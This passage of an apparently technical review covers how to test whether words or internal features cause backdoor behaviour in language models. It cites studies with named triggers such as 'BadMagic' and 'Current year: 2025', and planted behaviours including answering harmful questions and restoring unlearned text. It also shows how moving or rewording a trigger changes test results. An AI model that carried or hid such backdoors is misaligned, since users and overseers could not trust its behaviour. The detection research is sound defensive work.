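They illustrate this with a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, so every importance score depends on the model's confidence for that token. Suppose two models are both 98% confident that "excellent" is positive, but one gives the mask token a 10% chance of being positive and the other gives it 90%. The word's importance is 0.88 in the first model and 0.08 in the second, although both learned the same thing about it. Two models with the same backdoor could likewise give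 opposite results on a necessity test.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every example to each training batch, keeping the label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the token-removal methods they retested.

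The scores changed a great deal. In one comparison, Hase and colleagues tried random sets of tokens and kept the set with the best score. On the sentence-pair task, the sufficiency of these sets, where lower is better, rose from −1.5 points to 15.4. On a set of yes-or-no questions, their comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 points to 31.6. They explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push the confidence to 0 or 1. Some of the good scores on ordinary models therefore came from the masking.

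This remedy suits a developer who trains that way from the start, because the tested model is then the model in use. An investigator who retrains a suspicious model tests a different model. The masked copies keep about 21% of their tokens on average, so a one-token trigger would be missing from about 79% of the copies of poisoned examples. If those copies keep the planted label, the retrained model learns to give that label to masked text without a trigger. Further training on clean data alone could instead weaken the backdoor. The investigator can leave the model unchanged and apply the same masks to clean prompts to measure how often masking alone produces the planted output.

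Choosing the best of many random token sets beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. If someone picks tokens because they score well on a test, that score is no longer independent evidence that the tokens caused the output. The tester should try them again in other texts.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Some newer metrics avoid a cutoff by removing tokens at random. To test sufficiency, they keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, which lies between 0 and 1, and measure how much the model's predictions change. To test comprehensiveness, they remove each token with that probability. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that these metrics favour attribution methods that give high scores overall, because high scores keep more text in the sufficiency test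 and remove more in the comprehensiveness test.

Their correction raises each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ tokens equals a fixed share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Two maps of a ten-token prompt might both score the trigger 0.9. If the first map scores each of the remaining nine tokens 0.1 and the second scores each of them 0.5, the maps keep 1.8 and 5.4 tokens on average. Setting $\pi$ to 0.18 leaves the first map unchanged and requires $\alpha\approx3.06$ for the second. The second map then keeps the trigger with probability 0.72 and each other token with probability 0.12. Both maps now keep 1.8 tokens on average, but the first is more likely to keep the trigger and gets the better score, as it should. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison over the whole range of $\pi$ and report the area under the curve.

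The method compares attribution maps more fairly, but it still replaces removed tokens with zeros, one of the less familiar edits in Hase and colleagues' comparison. It also suits single words better than phrases. If a trigger needs three tokens and the test keeps each with a probability of 0.72, all three remain only 37% of the time, so a perfectly accurate map can look insufficient.

Huang and Chan also offer a version that keeps the model's attention pattern from the original text. For a backdoor, this could cause a false failure, because the trigger's effect on attention would remain after the trigger was removed.

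### Testing an alert instead of an output

Removing a trigger word can have a clear effect without showing that the word caused the model's answer. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, studied backdoors hidden in a model's code instead of its learned weights. When the trigger appears, the code shifts the model's internal state towards the attacker's goal. Their detector compares the internal states of successive layers with those for clean inputs and flags unusual patterns.

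They then used attribution to find the word most responsible for the alert, removed it and ran the detector again.

| Model and planted behaviour | Triggered inputs flagged | Trigger ranked first | Alert cleared by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, refusing to answer | 500 of 500 | 499 of 500 | 491 of 500 |
| BLIP, biased image search | 1,386 of 1,500 | 1,410 of 1,500 | 1,318 of 1,500 |

The BLIP result is better than it looks. Only 1,386 inputs had an alert to clear, so removal cleared about 95% of them.

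These are strong results for attribution, but they concern the detector's decision. The necessity test shows that the alert depended on the word, but does not directly establish whether Qwen3-VL would have answered the question without it. In this attack, removing the word would probably also stop the refusal, because the hidden code acts only when it finds the trigger. In a backdoor from poisoned data, part of a trigger might fall below the detector's threshold and still produce the planted output. Testing the backdoor itself would require running the shortened question through the model and checking that the refusal disappears. Briglia and colleagues say that an alert does not prove that a model has a backdoor.

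### Moving and rewording a trigger phrase

Findings conflict on how much the phrase's position matters in a transplant test on text. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested backdoors that make chat models answer harmful questions. They put each trigger at the start, in the middle or at the end of 50 questions and used a second model to judge whether the reply answered the question.

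| Model | Trigger | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | "BadMagic" | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | "Discussing OpenAI" | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B | "Current year: 2024" | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "BadMagic" | 50% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Discussing OpenAI" | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Current year: 2024" | 58% | 34% | 48% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger's position and wording make little difference. Some of their results fit this, but "Discussing OpenAI" lost more than half its effect on both models when it was placed at the end of the question. Fragments also varied in effect. On Qwen2.5, "BadMagic" worked on 50% of questions and "gic" on 6%. On Llama-2, "gic" worked on 32%, but the comparison doesn't include a success rate for questions without a trigger. In a separate experiment with "BadMagic" on the same base model, described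 below, the model answered about a quarter of harmful questions with no trigger, so most of the 32% may be unrelated to the fragment.

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, found much stronger dependence on position in another kind of backdoor. Their models had gone through unlearning, training meant to make a model forget certain material, here the Harry Potter books. The trigger, "current year: 2025" at the start of the prompt, brought the material back. They put irrelevant tokens in front of the trigger and measured how well the model reproduced the text word for word and answered questions about it.

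| Prompt | Word-for-word score | Question score |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start | 90.7 | 55.5 |
| Three tokens before the trigger | 1.4 | 42.1 |
| Seven tokens before the trigger | 1.0 | 27.6 |
| No trigger | 0.0 | 24.4 |

Rewording the trigger as "today's year:2025" had little effect, with a word-for-word score of 89.2. Moving the trigger by three tokens almost eliminated word-for-word recall, but the question score stayed far above its level without the trigger. A tester who looked only at the word-for-word score would have concluded that the moved trigger did nothing.

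The studies differ in what the trigger has to achieve. Li and colleagues' triggers only have to stop a chat model from refusing questions it can already answer, and any relevant answer counts as success. Shang and colleagues' trigger has to undo training that suppressed a particular text, and the stricter score requires the model to produce the exact words.

Shang and colleagues attribute the dependence on position to unlearning. For comparison, they trained ordinary backdoors on Llama-2 with the "BadMagic" trigger at the start, in the middle or at the end. On three of four tasks, the attack worked at least 98% of the time in every position. On the fourth, answering harmful questions, the success rate was 31–36% with the trigger and 24–26% without it. However, they trained a separate model for each position, so the comparison does not show what happens when someone moves a trigger after training.

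Their proposed mechanism is the attention sink, in which language models attend heavily to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. To test this, they blocked all attention to the first eight tokens, and word-for-word recall fell from 90.7 to 0.1. But the trigger is among those eight tokens, so the block also hid most or all of it from the rest of the model, which would be expected to make recall collapse with or without an attention sink.

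### Ablating and steering internal features

The same two tests apply inside the model. Ablation tests whether an internal component is necessary for the backdoor behavior by switching it off while the trigger is present. Steering tests whether the component is sufficient by adding its signal while the trigger is absent.

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (ICML 2026), Yu, Zhou and colleagues used a framework called Backdoor Attribution. They first trained a probe to show that the model's internal states contain recognizable signs of the backdoor. They then scored the attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a head's score as the average effect on the planted output when that head's output is set to zero. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate by more than 90%.

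Yu and colleagues also combined the signals of the important heads into a single vector. Adding it at one point in the model raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% on clean inputs, and subtracting it lowered the rate to nearly zero on triggered ones. Together these results are good evidence that the heads carry the backdoor's signal. However, switching off a head replaces its output with zero, and its normal output may never be close to zero. Switching off the same number of random heads would show how much of the effect comes from general damage to the model.

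Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested smaller components in Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. A trigger phrase after an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another makes it continue in German. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal state $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

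$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $h_j$ is how active feature $j$ is, $d_j$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant. Ablating a feature sets its $h_j$ to zero. Steering adds a multiple of $d_j$ to the state for an untriggered prompt.

They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text, and then intervened on those features. The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, on 100 prompts. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

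| Where the features are | French after steering | Fall in French after ablation | German after steering | Fall in German after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| Feed-forward part | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

All three places had features that detected the triggers almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream had much control over the output. Even there, only one of the four autoencoders could steer the model into French on more than 4% of prompts.

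Features with high attribution did not necessarily control the output language either. At the last layer, Antoun and colleagues measured attribution by multiplying each feature's activity by the gradient of a score comparing French with English words. Three candidate features ranked in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. Steering with any of them produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating all three raised the French rate from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues think these features reflect an output language that earlier layers have already determined. Ablation could also have failed to reduce French because other features at that layer carry the same information.

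Their ablation replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, which loses some information even before they ablate a feature. As a control, they make the replacement alone and count a result only if the model still switches language at least half the time. This is similar to running an inpainting program with an empty mask. Two autoencoders with perfect French detectors failed this check because the replacement alone reduced the French rate to zero, so any feature in them would have seemed necessary without it.

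Steering experiments also need a control. When Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, they still found features that steered the model into French 91% of the time and German 93% of the time. A feature for writing German can produce German whether or not the backdoor uses it. This result also casts doubt on their suggestion that German was hard to induce because the model had seen little of it. The features that detected the German trigger may have been the wrong ones to steer with.

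### When the planted output stops but the backdoor remains

A low attack success rate after ablation does not show that the backdoor is gone. If the planted output is a fixed apology and the tester counts only exact copies, the count falls to zero when the ablated model refuses in different words, even though the user still gets no answer. The count also falls if ablation damages the model so much that it writes nonsense.

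Shang and colleagues report that their attempt to block the attention sink largely eliminated the backdoor, but how well it worked depends on the measure. Word-for-word recall almost disappeared, but the model still answered many of the questions on triggered prompts. Its question score fell only from 55.5 to 40.8, not far below the original model's 46.3 before unlearning.

In Antoun and colleagues' best French run, ablation reduced the share of continuations in French from 82% to 3%, and 89% were then in English. In another run, French fell from 89% to 28%, but only 47% of continuations were then in English. The language detector classified the remaining quarter as neither language, which a count of French alone would not have shown.

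A better test compares the model's answers to the same prompts with and without the trigger, and counts reworded refusals as failures. It also checks that ablation has not harmed answers to clean prompts. Li and colleagues found that their method, which weakens about 0.1% of a model's neurons, cut attack success by more than 95% while keeping an average of 97% of the models' performance on ordinary benchmarks.

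### Triggers that are meanings

Some backdoors respond to the meaning of a text. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to prompts about certain subjects. One version, whose trigger was fruit, gave the reply to 91% of prompts about fruit and 1% of others. Another, whose trigger was fruit and snow sports together, gave it to 96% of prompts with both and 1% of harmless ones.

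A trigger defined by meaning has no fixed span to delete. For example, suppose the trigger is the topic of fruit and the prompt is "How do I stop cut mango and papaya going brown?" Deleting "mango" leaves a question about fruit, so the backdoor should still activate, and the word fails the necessity test even though it helped express the trigger. Deleting both fruits leaves a broken sentence. The tester needs a counterfactual prompt, rewritten to change the suspected meaning and as little else as possible while still reading naturally.

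| Edit | If the trigger is the word "mango" | If the trigger is fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "mango and" | Stops | Continues |
| Change the fruits to apple and pear | Stops | Continues |
| Change them to potato and parsnip | Stops | Stops |

The same tests apply when the trigger is a date or a situation. If a backdoor activates when the model represents the year as 2028, deleting "2028" may not be enough when the prompt also mentions an event from that year. To test necessity, the tester has to change every clue to the date consistently. To test sufficiency, the tester writes the same date into other prompts in several ways. One rewrite is weak evidence because it may also change the question's tone or difficulty, so the tester should compare it with rewrites that change those things but keep the date.

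Researchers can use internal features to choose which meanings to test. Qin and colleagues knew the planted reply and looked for features that would make the model more likely to give it. For the backdoor that needed both snow and fruit, their simplest method at first found features related only to snow, but it found fruit once they used prompts that already mentioned snow. In a blind test, one researcher received a list of candidate features, including astrological signs and divine guidance, and wrote prompts combining them to see which produced the reply. This sufficiency test identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

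The method did not work in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies. They found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but the features most similar to those vectors were unrelated to peanuts. The vectors were sufficient to produce the warning, but they did not show what normally causes it.
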